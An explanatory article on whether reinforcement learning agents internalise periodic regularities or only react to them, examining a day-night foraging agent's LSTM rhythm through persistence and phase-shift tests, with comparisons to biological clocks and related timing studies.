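# Whether reinforcement learning agents internalise regularities of their environment or only react to them

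## What it means for an agent to react, to remember and to internalise

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for some of its actions, and adjusts itself to collect more reward later. Environments tend to have regularities that would help with this, such as night following day, a gate opening at regular intervals, or food growing back where it grew before. An agent trained for long enough in such an environment often ends up acting at the right moment.

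An agent may act in time with a regularity of its environment by responding to a signal as it arrives, by counting from an earlier signal, or by running a process of its own that keeps step with the environment. The last of these is internalisation, in which the agent's own internal dynamics reproduce the regularity and guide its actions. An observer who only watches the behaviour may be unable to tell which of the three is happening.

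### Reward, value and policy

Most reinforcement learning divides time into discrete steps. At step t the agent receives an observation o(t) and picks an action a(t), and the environment responds with a reward r(t) and a new observation. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. Reward is immediate, but a good policy has to do well over the long run. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, defines the value of a state as the reward the agent can expect to accumulate from that state onward.

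The usual definition discounts the future. The return from step t is

G(t) = r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1, and the value of a state is the expected return from it. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works an example with γ = 0.99: a reward of 1 that lies 15 steps ahead counts for 0.86 now, and one that lies 17 steps ahead for 0.84. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward would count, and a penalty a few steps away could have no influence on the choice.

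The agent has to estimate these values from experience. A standard rule, temporal-difference learning, revises the estimate V after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + η [r + γ V(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the state the agent has just left, s′ the state it has reached, and η a small step size. The bracket is the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one (the reward just received plus the discounted value of the new state), and the rule moves the old estimate a little towards the better one. Over many repetitions, the effect of a low reward spreads to earlier states. If being outdoors at nightfall reduces reward, the state just before nightfall loses value first, then the state before that, until the agent has a reason to set off for home early. The agent has to try different actions to discover that going home increases reward at all. Often it takes the action that currently looks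 best most of the time, and a random one with some small probability ε.

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the values or the policy, and the agent learns by changing the network's weights, the adjustable numbers on its connections. If experimenters freeze the weights for a test, any adjustment the agent still makes must come from something other than weight changes.

### What the current observation leaves out

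Bad news can travel backwards in this way only if the agent can tell the earlier moments apart. If the agent can tell the time only from a light that is on by day and off by night, noon and the last minute before dusk give the same observation, although they may call for different actions. Similarly, a picture of a door could come from many places in a building. Murphy calls this perceptual aliasing. A problem is partially observable when observations leave out part of the environment's state. In such problems, a reactive policy, whose action depends only on the current observation, generally does worse than a policy that draws on the history.

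The simplest remedy is to hand the agent its last few observations together. That covers short gaps, but five consecutive readings of "light on" carry hardly more information about the hour than one does. A recurrent network goes further, because it carries an internal state from each time step to the next:

h(t+1) = f(h(t), o(t))

The hidden state h is a list of numbers that serves as the agent's memory. Once the weights are frozen, the function f stays the same, but an old observation can still affect the present action through the trace it left in h. The weights change slowly over training, while the hidden state changes at every step, even during a test in which nothing is learned.

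The LSTM (long short-term memory), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, is one such network. Each unit has a memory cell, and in the usual version three gates control it. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at every step from the current input and its own previous output. The forget gate multiplies the old content of the cell, the input gate scales the new content on offer, and the output gate sets how much of the cell the rest of the network receives:

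new cell = forget gate × old cell + input gate × candidate content

An LSTM cell holds its value for a long time when its forget gate is near 1 and its input gate is near 0. If the cell keeps its content and adds a small fixed amount at every step, it counts steps. Because the gates depend on the previous output of all the units, the units can also drive one another in a repeating cycle. The architecture does not determine which of these mechanisms a trained agent will use. *Emergence of Adaptive Circadian Rhythms in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Labash, Stelzer and colleagues, 2023) gives an LSTM layer to an agent that forages by day and shelters by night, because the agent's observations do not include the phase of the day, meaning the position within the day-night cycle. The presence of the layer does not show how the agent makes up for this missing information.

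### Three ways to be on time

In an imaginary village, a church bell rings once at seven in the morning and twice at seven in the evening. Three neighbours each feed a cat at seven in the evening. Ruth feeds hers when she hears the bell ring twice. Tomas turns over a twelve-hour sandglass at the morning bell and feeds his cat when the sand runs out. Ines gets restless around seven every evening, and the bells only keep her sense of time from drifting.

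Ruth has a reactive policy. Tomas has a cue-started counter, a memory that counts time steps from an external event and needs a new event to start again. Ines has an endogenous rhythm, which continues without a periodic input. As long as the bell-ringer is punctual, all three cats eat at seven, so watching the cats cannot show which neighbour uses which mechanism.

If the bell-ringer falls ill one day at noon, Ruth does not feed her cat that evening. Tomas feeds his cat once more, because the glass was already running, and then never again. Ines keeps feeding hers for days, perhaps a little earlier or later each time. Tomas and Ines still behave alike on the first evening, so a test that stops the signal has to run for longer than a single count to distinguish a counter from a rhythm.

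Suppose instead that the bells stay regular but move three hours later. Ruth and Tomas both switch to ten o'clock at once. Ines still feeds her cat at about seven at first, and may need several days to adjust. This gradual adjustment of an internal rhythm to the timing of an external one is called entrainment. It differs from persistence. If Tomas started turning the glass over whenever it ran out, he would have an endogenous rhythm too, but if he also stopped listening to the bell, he would stay three hours early.

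To apply the first disturbance to a recurrent network, an experimenter clamps the periodic input, or holds it at a constant value c, so the update becomes h(t+1) = f(h(t), c). The network then receives no periodic signal, provided that the agent's other inputs give no hint of the time. A counter runs to the end of its count and stops, while an endogenous rhythm keeps cycling.

Biologists know real cases of this kind. The cyanobacterium *Synechococcus elongatus* has a protein clock that keeps cycling in constant light or constant darkness. Its relative *Prochlorococcus marinus* has what biologists call an hourglass, which cycles daily under alternating light and dark but settles into a fixed state when the light stops changing. (The parallel with Tomas is loose, since light drives this bacterium throughout the day rather than only starting it off.) In *Robustness of clocks to input noise*,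 Monti, Lubensky and ten Wolde (2017) simulated a self-sustaining clock and two systems that depend on the daily light, and measured how much information each one's state carried about the time of day. With a clean light signal, all three carried almost the same amount. With a very noisy signal, the self-sustaining clock still carried more than 2 bits, enough to distinguish four times of day, while the other two carried less than 1 bit, too little to distinguish day from night reliably.

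Whether a self-sustaining clock or an hourglass works better depends on the kind of disturbance. *Biophysical clocks face a trade-off between internal and external noise resistance* (Pittayakanchit, Lu and colleagues, 2018) reports simulations in which the hourglass outperformed the self-sustaining clock when the noise came from inside the cell because there were too few copies of the clock proteins. In a perfectly regular world, neither keeps time better, so reward alone would probably give a learning agent little reason to prefer one over the other.

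A high score is therefore also weak evidence about how an agent works. Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022) point out in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent’s Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* that reinforcement learning agents can reach the same performance while differing in how far they react to the current state of the environment. They therefore perturbed what their agents observed to check how much the agents relied on memory.

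Researchers studying animal behaviour had met the same difficulty. In time-place learning, an animal learns that location A is the right one in one session and location B in the next. *Circadian clocks and memory* lists several ways to master this. The animal may use a clock, follow a cue that differs between the sessions, or remember the order. Experimenters can tell these apart by removing the cue and by skipping a session. After a skipped session, an animal that relies on order alone will go to A when B is due.

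### The biological criteria

To count as circadian, a biological rhythm of roughly 24 hours must meet further criteria, and Labash and colleagues use three that biologists generally accept. The rhythm must persist in constant conditions, without changes in light or temperature to indicate the time. It must be entrainable, so that an organism moved to another time zone adjusts to the new local time. It must also show temperature compensation, meaning that its period stays about the same across a wide range of temperatures, even though warmth speeds up most chemical reactions.

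The first criterion is an old one, since *Circadian rhythms revealed* dates the discovery of rhythms that persist after all time cues are removed to 1729. Honeybees, for example, can learn to visit a feeder at a set hour. In experiments recounted in *Ingeborg Beling and the time memory in honeybees*, Beling's trained bees kept up their timed visits under constant light, but the visits peaked earlier than in the field. Later work confirmed that the bees' clock runs faster in those conditions. Wahl compared trained bees at about 23 °C and about 31 °C and found no difference in their timing. The early visits under constant light show that a rhythm running without cues need not keep the exact period of the environment it came from, so Beling's bees would have failed a test that required an exact match.

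Persistence and entrainability carry over easily to a simulated agent. The experimenter holds the periodic input constant to test persistence and shifts its phase to test entrainability, using the environment's period instead of 24 hours. Temperature compensation does not carry over, and Labash and colleagues left it out because their simulated world has no temperature. One could instead test, for instance, whether the period stays steady when inputs unrelated to time change, but this would only be analogous to the biologists' criterion.

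*Time to Eat Your Vegetables*, a review of clocks in plant-eating insects, adds the requirement that the clock have an output and control some biological function. Similarly, a rhythm in an agent's hidden state would count as internalised only if it influences what the agent does.

### Does a successful agent need a model inside?

Two intuitions conflict here. The roboticist Rodney Brooks put forward the first in his 1991 paper "Intelligence without representation", where he proposed that the world is its own best model. A stored description takes effort to build and can go out of date, whereas a glance at the world is always current. His mobile robots ran on layers of simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering about, each of which linked sensors to motors fairly directly. On this view Ruth is the sensible neighbour, because the village already has a bell and a second clock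 in her head would only add something that could go wrong.

Brooks opposed the assumption in the artificial intelligence of his day that a machine needs an objective model of the world, with an entry for each individual thing, tracked over time. He did not object to all internal representation, and a later study also titled *Intelligence without Representation* quotes his complaint that critics often read his paper as advocating "absolutely no representation". A number that records how long the light has been on is much simpler than the kind of model he opposed.

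The second intuition is that anticipation requires internal information. If an agent has to act before an event, the event cannot trigger the action, so something inside the agent must carry information about when the event is due. The stronger form is that an agent that succeeds at many different tasks must contain a world model, an internal structure from which the environment's states or transitions can be predicted. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) claim to prove this for agents that can reach a wide range of multi-step goals in a fully observed environment. They grant that the success of agents trained without an explicit model has largely supported Brooks's view, but point to growing evidence that such agents learn implicit models.

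For an agent that only has to act on time, the argument from anticipation shows that it needs information beyond the current observation whenever that observation gives no warning. This information need not come from an internal rhythm, since Tomas gets it from a sandglass. Showing that an agent has an internal rhythm takes further evidence, and showing that it has a world model takes more still, because a rhythm by itself predicts one variable and contains nothing about what the agent's actions would do.

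An agent can partly fit both intuitions. Murphy describes an agent as updating its internal state in two steps. It first predicts its next state from its present one, then corrects the prediction using the new observation. Ruth doesn't make the prediction. Ines can rely on predictions for some days, but she still needs the bell to correct them.

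## A day-night task in which reacting comes too late

Labash and colleagues designed their foraging task so that an agent that waits for the signal loses points every evening. The world is a five-by-five grid. A three-by-three block is the food area, the bottom right cell is home, and the other fifteen cells are a transit zone with neither food nor shelter. The food area always contains one food item. The agent earns 1 point for collecting it, and a new one then appears at a random place in the block.

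A day lasts 40 time steps, 20 of them light and 20 dark. There is as much food at night as by day, but the agent loses 2.5 points for every dark step it spends away from home. It can collect at most one item per step, so foraging at night never raises its score. The best plan is to eat for as long as possible and still be home by dark.

The task runs in a grid-world simulator that Labash, Tampuu and colleagues (2018) introduced in *APES*. In this simulator, an agent picks up food by moving onto the food's cell, and it can turn and move in a single action. The foraging agent can move up, down, left or right, or stand still, so the number of steps between two cells is the difference in their rows plus the difference in their columns.

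At every step the agent receives its own position, the direction it faces, the position of the food and the daylight signal, which is 1 by day and 0 by night. The observation lacks only the time of day. Because the signal stays at 1 for twenty steps, the observation at step 3, when the agent should keep eating, can be identical to the one at step 18, when it should already be heading home.

### The cost of waiting for dark

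Labash and colleagues say the shortest way home from the food area takes four steps. This is true only if the food area is in the corner diagonally opposite home. The nearest food cell is then two rows and two columns from home, and the farthest is four rows and four columns away, or eight steps.

An agent that waits until darkness falls to leave the nearest food cell needs four moves to get home. It is penalised for three steps if its position is counted after each move, because the fourth move brings it home, and for four steps if its position is counted before each move. From the farthest cell, it is penalised for seven or eight steps.

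| Position when darkness falls | Steps to home | Points lost, counting after each move | Points lost, counting before each move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nearest food cell | 4 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Farthest food cell | 8 | 17.5 | 20 |

An agent that never leaves home scores zero, since it collects nothing and loses nothing. To beat it, the late agent has to collect at least eight items during the day if it is always on the nearest cell when darkness falls, and up to twenty-one if it is always on the farthest.

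It probably can't collect that many, by a rough estimate. The first item is on average six steps from home, and each new item is about two steps from the last, so an agent that uses all twenty light steps can expect about eight items. If it is on an average food cell, six steps from home, when darkness falls, it loses 12.5 or 15 points and ends up well below zero. An agent that turns back in time has fewer steps for eating and collects perhaps five items, but it keeps all five points. An agent that can only react to the light would therefore struggle to do better than staying at home all day.

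Labash and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, so a penalty of 2.5 eight steps ahead still counts for about 2.3. That is enough for an agent to learn to leave early if it can determine how late it is.

### The network and its training

The agent is a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates a Q-value for each action. The Q-value is the expected discounted return from taking that action now and following the agent's policy afterwards. Except when exploring, the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value.

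Labash and colleagues used a variant called a dueling Q-network, which splits the estimate in two. One branch estimates V, the value of the present situation, and the other estimates A(a), the advantage of each action a over the alternatives. The network combines them as

Q(a) = V + [A(a) − max A]

where max A is the largest of the five advantages. For the best action the bracket is zero, so Q equals V, and for every other action the bracket gives the cost of choosing it instead. Without the subtraction, the network could add any constant to V and take it off every A without changing its output, and the two branches would have no fixed meaning.

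A small convolutional layer, which applies the same filters at every position on the grid, first processes the positions of the agent and the food. Two layers of 32 units then combine the result with the agent's orientation and the daylight signal. Their output goes to an LSTM layer with 128 cells. This is the only part of the network that carries information from one time step to the next, so any information the agent has about the hour must be held there.

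Training consisted of 37,500 episodes of 160 steps, or four full days each, which comes to six million steps. The network learns by moving Q(a) towards a target:

y = r + γ max Q⁻(a′)

Here r is the reward just received, and the second term is the discounted value of the best next action a′. The target depends on the network's own estimates, which can make training unstable, so a slowly changing copy of the network computes Q⁻. After every step, the copy's weights move a thousandth of the way towards those of the current network. For further stability, the agent learns from a memory of its last 1,000 episodes, drawing sixteen at random for each weight update.

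At first all of the agent's actions were random. The random share fell steadily to 10% over the first three quarters of training and stayed there. An agent that wanders randomly does badly in this world because it spends most of its nights outdoors. The network can still learn from this wandering because the target is calculated as if the agent took the best next action, whatever it actually did next.

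Labash and colleagues trained seven models from different random starting weights and tested them after every tenth episode. After roughly 5,000 episodes, the average score was still not positive, so the agents did no better than one that never left home. The average peaked at around 8,000 episodes, when about three quarters of the actions in training were still random under the exploration schedule. It then fell slightly and settled near the optimum.

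### What the trained agent does on a normal day

To examine the finished behaviour, Labash and colleagues ran one trained model 1,000 times and recorded when it left home, entered the food area, left the food area and got back. On the first four days, the number it had met in training, it typically left home on the first light step, the best possible moment. It entered the food area a few steps later. In the evening it almost always got home on time or at most four steps late. (In longer runs it began to leave home a few steps late after the fourth day.)

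The agent needs no sense of time to leave punctually in the morning, because it can go when the light comes on. A punctual return in the evening is better evidence of anticipation. To get home on time from at least four steps away, the agent must have set off while it was still light, when nothing in its current observation indicated that night was close. A return four steps late is weaker evidence, because a purely reactive agent could do the same if it was on the nearest food cell when darkness fell.

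### Why a good score does not show internalisation

Anticipation rules out Ruth's method but not Tomas's sandglass. An LSTM cell could count the steps since dawn, and the agent would head home when that count plus the number of steps needed to get there reached twenty. In training, dawn always came again, which would have restarted the count.

Labash and colleagues accept that a simple counter triggered by changes in daylight is one of the optimal solutions to the task as trained, and they leave open what makes training produce a counter or a rhythm. Because every training episode consisted of four regular days, an agent could in principle ignore the light and follow a fixed timetable from the first step. One could not identify such an agent from its score or its behaviour under normal conditions. Labash and colleagues base their claim that their agent internalised the rhythm on tests under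 conditions it had not met in training. Its rhythm continued when they held the daylight signal constant and readjusted when they shifted it.

The foraging task at least penalises agents that only react, which not every timing task does. *Chronocooked* (Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez et al., 2026) presents a benchmark set in a small grid-world kitchen. In its simplest task, the agent puts an onion in an oven, waits for a hidden timer to run out, and earns 1 point for delivering the soup. Trying the oven too early has no effect and carries no penalty, so an agent can behave optimally by trying it at every step until the soup comes out, without knowing the cooking time.

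Besides the reward, Pednekar and colleagues therefore record how long the oven has been on when the agent begins the unbroken run of attempts that ends with it getting the soup. If that time is zero, the agent has been checking all along. If it is close to the cooking time, the agent probably has some estimate of how long cooking takes. Continual checking would not help the forager, because by the time it sees darkness it is already too far from home.

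### Variants and later work

The foraging study appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2023, and no other group seems to have directly replicated it. The broadest check is still in the original paper, which repeats the experiment with nine changes to the set-up, including other optimisation algorithms, smaller layers and two other kinds of recurrent network. In almost all cases, a rhythm with the period of the environment survived constant light or constant darkness. The exception was the simplest recurrent network, which has no gates and developed a faster rhythm. Separately, an agent trained with a combined penalty on large weights failed to readjust after a shift. The rhythm is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one architecture, although all nine variants came from the same laboratory and used the same small world.

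The closest later experiment is in *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent* (Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). The agent, which also has an LSTM layer, watches a video one frame at a time and has to mark every fourth frame. It gains 1 point for each correct mark and loses 1 point for each wrong or missed one. After training, most of the LSTM units oscillated once every four steps, and the units with the most influence on the decision to mark oscillated most strongly. When Pednekar and colleagues replaced the video with an unchanging blank one, the agent still marked five intervals in a row and earned the full 5 points per episode.

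This supports the idea that reinforcement learning can produce a self-sustaining rhythm, but the task differs from foraging. The four-frame interval exists only in the reward rule and not in the video, so the agent has no external rhythm to readjust to. The runs also last only twenty steps, half a day in the foraging world. Strangely, agents trained on a blank video from the start never learned the task. The agent apparently needed coherent, changing images to acquire the rhythm, though it could do without them afterwards.

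Repeating internal patterns also appear in agents whose tasks have nothing to do with time. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran trained agents on the same maze or video-game level repeatedly, without clearing their memory between attempts. The agents' hidden states settled into closed loops and returned to them after a disturbance. Li and colleagues attribute the loops to the restarts, which give the network nearly the same sequence of observations each time. Such a loop could be a driven cycle, a repeating internal pattern that lasts only while a periodic input sustains it. If so, it would die out once the restarts stopped.

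## Does the rhythm continue when the input stops changing?

A repeating pattern in an agent's hidden state may come from the agent or from its environment. Recording the pattern while the environment is also repeating cannot distinguish between the two. The persistence test removes the repetition from the input while the agent keeps running.

### How the test works

The experimenter first runs the trained agent under normal conditions, with its weights frozen, until its hidden state is in step with the environment, then holds the periodic input constant and records both the hidden state and the agent's actions. Both records are needed because a rhythm in the hidden state might not affect what the agent does, and feedback from the agent's surroundings might help sustain a rhythm in its behaviour.

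In the foraging task, the daylight signal can be clamped at 1 for permanent day or at 0 for permanent night. Labash and colleagues clamped it at the end of the fourth night, and this timing affects what each kind of agent should do. In permanent day, the light comes on as usual that morning and then stays on, so a counter that starts at dawn gets one last cue. In permanent night, there is no new dawn, but a counter that started at the last dusk may still run out and send the agent outdoors once.

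| Kind of agent | Permanent day | Permanent night |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive policy | Keeps foraging | Stays at home |
| Cue-started counter | Goes home once, timed from the last dawn, and does not repeat the trip on schedule | Makes at most one outing, timed from the last dusk |
| Endogenous rhythm | Leaves the food area about once every 40 steps | Hidden state keeps cycling, whether or not the agent goes out |

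Any difference between a counter and a rhythm therefore has to show from the second clamped day onwards.

Permanent day is also the better condition for testing behaviour. In permanent night, the agent observes darkness, which in training was always a good reason to stay at home. An agent with an internal rhythm might therefore stay at home for the whole test, so a lack of outings would not be evidence that it lacks one.

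### Why a stable loop can still die out

Under a clamped input c, the network applies the same update f(h, c) at every step. Whether it keeps oscillating depends on what f does to neighbouring hidden states. Suppose f is contractive, meaning that two hidden states that receive the same input always end up closer together, by at least some factor λ below 1. After t steps, the distance between them satisfies

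‖h(t) − h′(t)‖ ≤ λᵗ ‖h(0) − h′(0)‖

Li and colleagues use this property to explain the loops in their maze and video-game agents. They prove that if a network is contractive and its input repeats every T steps, its hidden state converges to a single loop of T steps. A constant input repeats at every step, so T is 1 and the loop is a single point. The proof therefore also implies that the oscillation stops when the input is held constant, provided the network is still contractive under that input.

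A disturbance test cannot replace clamping. Li and colleagues left the observations running when they disturbed the hidden state, and under those conditions a driven cycle recovers just as a limit cycle does. A swing pushed once per cycle returns to its usual height after a knock, but it comes to rest when the pushing stops.

A network can keep up a rhythm under constant input only if it does not contract in every direction. States near the cycle must move towards it, but states at different points along the cycle must stay apart. If they merged, the network's state would no longer indicate its phase in the rhythm.

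### Permanent day and permanent night

Labash and colleagues gave one trained model four normal days, or 160 steps, followed by 160 steps of permanent day or permanent night. They ran each condition 1,000 times, averaged the activation of the LSTM layer, and counted how often the agent left the food area at each step. The activation changed shape after the fourth day but kept a period of roughly 40 steps in both conditions, and the agent kept leaving the food area in the same rhythm.

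The average kept oscillating, so the runs must have stayed roughly in step for four days without any signal to align them. If they had drifted apart, the peaks of some would have cancelled the troughs of others and the average would have flattened.

These results rule out a reactive policy. They also count against a simple counter, which would have stopped after the first clamped day. The rhythm is not a default property of the LSTM layer, which showed none under constant light before training.

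The rhythm also continued under clamping in almost all nine variants of the set-up. These included LSTM layers of 32 and 96 cells instead of 128, a smaller layer of 8 units in front of the LSTM, and a gated recurrent unit (a similar network with fewer gates) in place of the LSTM.

The plain recurrent network passes the persistence test only in the narrow sense that its rhythm continues without periodic input. The rhythm is faster than the 40-step day, so it does not reproduce the regularity of the environment. The network still behaved well when the light alternated normally, adjusting to a shifted day about as well as the other variants did, presumably because the periodic light held it to the 40-step day. One therefore cannot infer the period of a free-running rhythm from punctual behaviour, and experimenters should report separately whether a rhythm persists and whether it has the right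 period.

Labash and colleagues repeated the clamping tests after every hundredth training episode and analysed the frequencies present in the activity of one typical LSTM neuron. Once the rhythm had appeared in the permanent-day tests, it remained for the rest of training, but in the permanent-night tests it vanished and came back several times.

They suggest that the rewards may explain this. By day the agent has to keep track of time to avoid returning late, but at night it can wait for the light. Training therefore rewards keeping time in the light but hardly rewards it in the dark. Weight changes that improve something else could switch the night rhythm off or on without lowering the score much.

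If this is right, the 1,000 runs in permanent night describe the network only at the end of training, and the results might have been different some hundreds of episodes earlier. Whether an agent has an endogenous rhythm could also depend on which input is held constant. The functions f(h, 1) and f(h, 0) use the same weights but are different dynamical systems, so one may oscillate while the other settles to a fixed point. An agent's rhythm could therefore continue in constant light but stop in prolonged darkness.

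### A rhythm on a blank screen

Pednekar and colleagues ran a similar test on their video agent, which has to mark every fourth frame. It scored a perfect 5.00 both on a blank video and on one that repeated a single frame. On seven ordinary videos not used in training, it scored between 4.59 and 4.99.

The agent scored lowest, 4.35, on a video made of random frames. Missing an interval lowers the score by two points compared with marking it correctly, so the loss of 0.65 points corresponds to about one missed interval in every three episodes, if misses were the only errors. Pednekar and colleagues attribute the lower scores to greater change from frame to frame, but the scores follow the amount of change only loosely. The agent scored 4.76 on the ordinary video with by far the most change, which was higher than its scores on four calmer ones.

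The internal recordings fit the behaviour. The strongest pattern shared by the 256 LSTM units repeated every four steps and accounted for 56% of the variance in their activity. Pednekar and colleagues report that the oscillations kept the same frequencies on all the test videos, though their strength changed. Agents trained to mark every second, third or fifth frame developed rhythms with those periods instead.

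In another variant, the agent had to wait for a red frame before it began marking. The units oscillated weakly and at unrelated frequencies until the red frame appeared, then strongly, at about one cycle per four frames, for at least four intervals. The cue seems to have started a repeating process. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2019), which used a different timing task, the recurrent agents' LSTM units instead behaved like counters.

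The blank-video result is weaker evidence than the perfect score suggests. The video lasts twenty steps, exactly as long as a training episode, and the correct marks come at the same five moments in every episode. A network that had learned a fixed twenty-step sequence from the start of the episode could also score 5.00. A blank video of several hundred frames would show whether the marks continue past the length of an episode. The foraging test is stronger evidence on this point because it ran for 320 steps, while training episodes had lasted 160.

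The four-frame interval exists only in the reward rule, so clamping the video removes no timing signal that the agent could have been following. Clamping does remove any visual landmarks, and the perfect score shows that the agent did not need them. Pednekar and colleagues did not run a phase-shift test, so it remains unknown whether an outside signal could shift this rhythm once it is running.

Agents trained from the start on constant or random frames failed to learn the task, as did the one trained on a blank video. Learning it may well require coherent, changing images. But Pednekar and colleagues trained only one agent on each kind of video, for the same number of iterations as the original, so some of the failures could be due to bad luck or slow learning.

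In Pednekar and colleagues' later kitchen benchmark, the scene stays still while the soup cooks, apart from the agent's own movements. They found that recurrent agents with enough memory still learned to wait longer before trying the oven when the cooking time was longer. Learning to keep time therefore does not always require a changing scene, although an agent that walks about changes its own input.

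### A rhythm that lasts and a rhythm that fades

The four clamped days in the foraging task cover only four cycles, and a counter could mimic the first. A rhythm that lost 5% of its amplitude each cycle would still have 81% of it after four cycles, and on a plot it would look much like one that never fades. After fifty cycles it would have 8%. The video task has the same limitation, with only five intervals.

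Biologists usually run this test for longer. *Evolution of self-sustained circadian rhythms is facilitated by seasonal change of daylight* cites leaf movements that continue for at least a week in darkness and rodents that keep up their daily rhythm for several months. A simulated agent doesn't tire or die, so an experimenter could easily hold its input constant for a thousand days.

A quicker method is to push the hidden state close to the middle of its loop while the input is clamped, so that the oscillation becomes very small, and then let the network run. If the loop is a limit cycle, the small oscillation should grow back to full size, and an oversized one should shrink to it. A fading rhythm would shrink in both cases. Labash and colleagues describe the loop in their network as a stable periodic orbit, partly because of how it appeared during training, but their four clamped days do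 not show this by themselves.

Noise makes it harder to tell a fading rhythm from a self-sustained one in living cells. *Quantification of Circadian Rhythms in Single Cells* fitted models of both kinds to recordings of single cells and could reject neither. According to *Theoretical chronobiology of circadian timing*, a recent review, the rhythms of many mammalian cells are weak, noisy or even damped, and random disturbances keep them going.

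The foraging agent is also subject to random disturbances, because each new food item appears at a random place. These disturbances could sustain an oscillation that would otherwise fade, but its phase would differ between runs, so the average over 1,000 runs would flatten out. The average did not flatten, which makes a quickly fading rhythm sustained by the food unlikely, though a slowly fading one is still possible.

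### Other explanations, and how to test them

Labash and colleagues held the signal constant from step 160 onwards, which is where every training episode had ended, so the network faced a constant signal and an untrained stretch of time at once. Its average activation fell markedly during the fourth night, and Labash and colleagues think this happened because nothing in training depended on the activation level just before an episode ended. The change in the shape of the rhythm after day four may therefore have little to do with the constant signal. Holding the signal constant from the second day instead would separate the two effects, because the following days would still fall within the trained length.

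Labash and colleagues attribute the oscillation under constant light purely to the dynamics of the trained network. This claim goes slightly further than their test supports, because they held only the daylight signal constant. The agent could still observe its own position and that of the food. An agent that walked home and started counting when it arrived would give itself a new cue in every cycle. Its rhythm would persist under constant light, but would depend partly on observing its position in the grid.

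Agents can use their own actions to keep time. In the kitchen benchmark, Pednekar and colleagues therefore count how many different action sequences an agent performs while it waits. If it always performs the same sequence, it may be using its movements as a clock. For the forager, the direct control would be to hold every input constant, including the two positions, and test whether the LSTM layer still cycles. The blank-video test already meets this standard. The video agent could not change what it saw, because both of its actions advance the video by one frame.

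A constant input is also unfamiliar to the agent, because the light was never on for more than twenty steps in a row during training. If a rhythm dies out under permanent light, this may be because prolonged light pushes the network into states that training never shaped. The agent may still use an internal rhythm in normal conditions. Conversely, a rhythm that appears only under permanent light may play no part in the agent's normal timing. The plain recurrent network's fast oscillation could be an example.

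One remedy is to replace the periodic signal with an irregular one. If the light switches on and off at random, the network still receives both familiar values but gets no regular timing cue. The video agent had a similar test with random frames, on which it scored 4.35. Its rhythm largely continued under both constant and erratic input, so the unfamiliarity of a constant image is unlikely to have produced the rhythm.

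To check that the persisting rhythm is the one the agent normally uses, an experimenter can intervene on the hidden state. Li and colleagues did something similar with an agent navigating an unfamiliar maze. They gave it the parts of the hidden state most closely related to its behaviour once it had learned the route, and randomised the rest. It typically settled on the best route in about 50 steps, compared with about 250 without this help. In the foraging task, one could copy the hidden state from late afternoon into an agent at midday. If the internal rhythm controls the return home, the agent should leave early even though the light and its surroundings have not changed.

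A more basic limitation is that the 1,000 clamped runs all come from one trained model, so they show how reliably that model behaves, not how often training produces a rhythm. The frequency analyses use a single test run for each condition at each stage of training. The phase response measurements provide some further support, because they used a second, independently trained model and required its rhythm to continue under constant conditions into the sixth day. The architecture variants also provide some support, although each changes part of the set-up.

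Labash and colleagues note that different random starting weights can lead to different strategies. The remedy is to train many networks that differ only in their starting weights, clamp each at both values, and report how many keep the rhythm. Ten networks would be a start, but even if all ten kept the rhythm, a true failure rate as high as about 26% would be compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence level.

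### What a fading rhythm could still be worth

An agent whose rhythm dies out after a few days of constant light may still have internalised something about its environment. In the foraging world, dawn comes every 40 steps, so a rhythm that would take ten days to fade gets a fresh signal long before it weakens noticeably. It can bring the agent home on time just as well as a rhythm that never fades. The same holds for the biological clocks that Pittayakanchit and colleagues simulated, as long as there is no noise.

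In the foraging task, the rhythm lasted for at least four days without a signal, even though every day of training was the same. One might have expected such training to produce something less than a self-sustained clock. *Could photoperiodic responses have evolved before the emergence of circadian clocks?* points to mathematical models in which natural selection favours self-sustained rhythms only when day length and other conditions vary, while an hourglass is enough when every day is the same.

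A strict pass mark would also group an agent whose rhythm fades over fifty cycles with a purely reactive one. *Quantification of Circadian Rhythms in Single Cells* suggests that it may be more reasonable to describe cells on a continuous scale than to sort them into rhythmic and arrhythmic ones. For an agent, one could report how many cycles its rhythm takes to lose half its amplitude under each constant input. At a loss of 5% per cycle, that would be between thirteen and fourteen cycles, or about two simulated weeks.

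## Does the rhythm readjust when the environment shifts?

A rhythm that never fades can still bring the agent home at the wrong time. Suppose the network's own cycle lasted 41 steps instead of 40. Without correction, it would fall one step further behind every day, and after ten days the agent would set off for home ten steps late. Human clocks can also drift by more than an hour a day in constant dim light, according to *Relationship between Circadian Phase Delay without Morning Light and Phase Advance*. Even a clock with exactly the right period would stay wrong by a fixed amount if the environment's schedule shifted and nothing corrected the clock.

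A useful rhythm therefore has to run without the signal and still respond to it. These two demands conflict to some extent. *Time after time* (del Olmo, Ector and Herzel, 2026) describes how rigid clocks resist disturbances but can follow only a narrow range of external cycles, while easily reset clocks follow a wide range but are more affected by noise.

### The jet-lag test

To test whether the rhythm readjusts, Labash and colleagues delayed a trained agent's light-dark schedule once, by lengthening either the second day or the second night from 20 steps to 30. Days and nights then last 20 steps again, but each dawn comes ten steps later than on the old schedule. This delay is a quarter of a cycle, comparable to flying west across six time zones. The weights stay frozen and training never included a shift, so any readjustment must come from how the hidden state responds to the light.

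Labash and colleagues ran each version 1,000 times. On day 3 the agent left the food area earlier than it needed to in both versions, and slightly more so after the long night. It gradually corrected its timing on days 4 and 5, and matched the new schedule from day 6.

Swapping day and night completely shifts the cycle by 20 steps, the largest shift possible. After this swap, the agent took about four cycles to readjust, which is as long as a whole training episode.

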